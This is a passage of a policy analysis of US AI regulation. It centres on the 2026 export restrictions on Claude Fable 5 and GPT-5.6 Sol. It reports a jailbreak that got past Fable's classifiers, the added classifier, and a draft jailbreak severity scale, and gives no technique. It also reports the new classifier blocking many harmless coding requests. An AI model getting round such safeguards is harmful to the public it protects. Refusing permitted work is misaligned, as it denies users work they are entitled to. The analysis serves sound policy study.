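Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's forecast, finds support in both parties for a mandatory framework but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Most legislation also needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. A law that President Trump opposes is therefore unlikely in the next two years, and the three state laws will probably remain the main binding American rules for frontier developers unless he accepts a compromise.

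### Whether regulators are turning to uplift

Supporters of uplift-based rules might expect regulators to focus on uplift more and more as models improve. Several developments since 2023 support this:

- The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to consider whether a model lowers the barriers to weapons and cyberattacks.
- California has turned capability thresholds from a voluntary practice into a legal duty for large developers.
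- The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly by assistance that the public cannot get elsewhere, which is closer to uplift than California's "expert-level assistance".
- The June order and Gottheimer's bill would have the government test abilities itself.

Other developments point towards company size, transparency or content:

- Apart from the June order, the texts whose triggers are described here rely at least partly on training compute, its cost, revenue or spending to decide whom they cover.
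- Most of the duties in the American laws are to publish, report and submit to audits. Trahan's office, in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), described the June draft as a way to make the leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers national.
- Dean Ball, who helped write the proposal to regulate companies by their research spending, called in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* for transparency duties with that trigger and a three-year pause on several kinds of state AI law.
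- The rules that forbid something outright mostly concern content, such as Europe's new ban on systems that make non-consensual nudes.

The items on the first list show more interest in capability than in uplift. The June order measures a model's performance on a cyber benchmark, with no novices and no comparison group. Biden's 2023 order, whose wording was closest to uplift, is no longer in force. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the California law specifies how to compare people with and without a model. Researchers and companies ran the largest uplift trials so far without any law requiring them to.

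Cyber incidents have also drawn lawmakers' attention to what models do on their own. The Kill Switch bill followed the breach at Hugging Face, and Trahan's rewrite would add duties concerning AI systems that help build other AI systems. Uplift measures how much a model helps a person, so it fits neither problem well.

The forecast is therefore right about capability but not yet about uplift. Regulators will probably keep using compute and company size to decide which developers to regulate, and will increasingly test models' abilities to decide which ones deserve closer attention. Uplift has the best chance of becoming a legal standard in biology, because people still have to do much of the work there. The first strong sign of this would be a regulator's rule, perhaps in the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, specifying the users and baseline that developers must use in their tests.

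## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the American government restricted two companies' most capable models without a law written for the purpose. It barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence, and it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two cases are the best evidence so far of how officials act when a model's abilities worry them and no statute prescribes a response.

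### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 was released to the public with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic justified the classifiers by citing the uplift the model could give attackers over search engines and other sources.

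Nobody had found a universal jailbreak before the release, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Amazon's researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the company told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all frontier models concerned him.

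Accounts of the next day differ. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to an official, the administration spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

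On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### What the government was worried about

Officials gave several explanations. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, by Freifeld and Shepardson, reports that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 2026). Other officials told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had failed to honour the cyber order of 2 June (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic says that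 the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

These explanations are compatible, because if a jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos 5, foreign militaries could use them too. The timing and Sacks's account make the jailbreak the most likely trigger, but the jailbreak doesn't explain why the letter also covered Mythos 5. Approved users of that model already had it without cyber safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards changed nothing for them. Lutnick restricted Mythos 5 anyway, then restored it to government-approved organisations before he restored Fable. The concern with Mythos 5 was probably what the model could do and who could use it.

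The severity of the jailbreak is harder to establish. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same software flaws that Fable had found in Amazon's tests. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. By that comparison, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift over models they could already use.

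The comparison shows only that Amazon's examples were easy. It doesn't show whether the same technique could have unlocked harder attacks that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could carry out, though Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, so outsiders have mostly heard one side of the technical argument. Anthropic also says that CAISI, which is part of Lutnick's own department, tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, CAISI's assessment conflicts with the supposed reason for the restrictions, which was that the safeguards were too weak for the model to be offered safely.

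The two sides also disagreed about how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models for one would halt almost all new releases. That is a strong objection to a recall, but a narrow jailbreak of Fable could still matter more than one of a weaker model, because Fable can do more damage if the jailbreak becomes broader. A capability threshold can identify the models that need strong safeguards, but regulators need a second standard to decide when those safeguards have failed badly enough to withdraw a model.

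### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 had rerouted flagged requests to Opus 4.8 from the start, in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate is much higher in biology and chemistry, where Fable reroutes most requests. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough for a model that might help well-resourced attackers with risky research.

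During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with the government to train another classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. For a more harmful technique, even a 1 per cent failure rate would be a problem, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Developers therefore also need to detect repeated attempts, which is one reason Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days.

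The new classifier also flags more of programmers' harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, although Anthropic regards the behaviour in Amazon's report as routine defensive work. The security gain may be small because Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just found could identify the same flaws. The change helps only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop it from doing so.

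Anthropic has since said that Fable should refuse to write malware or help someone break into a network, but may fix known flaws and analyse attacks. It may also look for new flaws that other widely available models could find, but "high-uplift" searches, for flaws those models would miss, should be blocked. This uplift test for individual requests will be hard to apply accurately, because nobody may know how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. Anthropic therefore uses a "safety margin", blocking many requests that are probably harmless.

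### A scale for jailbreak severity

Anthropic is also drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so that companies and governments can agree on how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scores each jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
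| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scores combine into a level from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is accurate, the jailbreak in that report would probably score at or near CJS-0.

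Capability gain is uplift measured against a moving baseline. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A moving baseline is suitable for deciding how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, but judging whether a model is dangerous still requires a fixed one.

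The measure also gives the most weight to help for experts. A jailbreak that let thousands of novices carry out attacks that experts already find easy might get a low score for capability gain, even though it could do a lot of damage. The other measures would only partly offset this. As with capability thresholds, someone independent should assign the scores if governments will act on them.

### OpenAI's limited release

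On 26 June, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. According to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that the government played a more active role, approving access customer by customer. OpenAI released the model more widely in July, after CAISI evaluated it and OpenAI's technical staff travelled to Washington to answer questions (Quartz, 2026).

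This case is better evidence than Fable's that the government will act on capability. Reports of the request mention Sol's abilities in coding, biology and cybersecurity, not a jailbreak. Sol was also below OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. Officials therefore wanted restrictions at a lower level of ability than the one that would have triggered OpenAI's strictest rules. They did not publish that level, so the next developer could not tell whether its model would reach it.

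The government's treatment of Sol also weakens the suspicion that it restricted Fable purely out of a grudge against Anthropic. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. But the request to OpenAI was much milder than the order to Anthropic, which carried criminal penalties, so hostility could still be part of the reason for the harsher method.

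OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," CNA reports. Unlike testing, choosing customers gives officials a power they could use to favour companies that support the administration or leave out a competitor of a firm already on the list. OpenAI wanted a wider release for commercial reasons, but the risk of favouritism is still real.

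### Export law and nationality

Lutnick's letter was the first use of export controls on AI models and access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export law covers goods and technology sent abroad, as well as technology released to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never gets the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this access as a release of the model, and notes that the regulations have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

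The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, which can amount to a slow transfer of the technology to foreign laboratories. The essay responds that the export rules on releases to foreigners exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more favourable to the government. He finds its legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may leave the legal question unsettled.

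Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. The regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but his order covered all foreign nationals. It required a licence for a British hospital's security team but not for an American criminal. The criminal was kept out only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, and American defenders lost access too. More than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end and for a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

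In an 18 June letter from Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four members of Congress, including Obernolte and Lieu, asked Lutnick for the criteria behind his decision. They wanted to know whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. With a published capability threshold, they would have known most of the answers in advance.

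Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and had not required review by other departments. He added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the June order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). That threat makes the process much less voluntary than the order's text suggests. Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include working with the government on protocols for future models (techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

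A voluntary system may need some power of compulsion behind it, as CEPA acknowledges in an otherwise critical commentary. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The June episode is a good reason to give officials that power by statute, with a stated threshold and a way to contest decisions, rather than have them exercise it through private letters.

### Formal staged release

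In an editorial republished by Mint, The Economist describes an emerging practice in which the government evaluates a model and the developer then releases it to trusted institutions before everyone else. The magazine calls this a good start that needs formal rules. It proposes that elected leaders decide how much risk to tolerate and leave the evaluation to technical experts. It suggests an industry body under government supervision, similar to those in finance and electric power.

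The Economist opposes permanent restrictions, partly because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. It also warns that holding back several generations of models would concentrate power in the few organisations allowed to use them, and that society would find it harder to absorb those advances all at once than in smaller steps. Each stage should therefore have a time limit, extended only if evaluators find a specific problem.

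Formal rules could also address much of Altman's objection. A regulator could publish which kinds of organisation qualify for early access, such as software maintainers, hospitals and power companies, and let the developer choose among them. Officials would still influence who got access first, but they would find it harder to favour particular companies. The evaluators would also need conflict-of-interest rules. Amazon, whose report led to Fable's withdrawal, develops its own models, and an industry body would often have to rely on one competitor's evidence against another.
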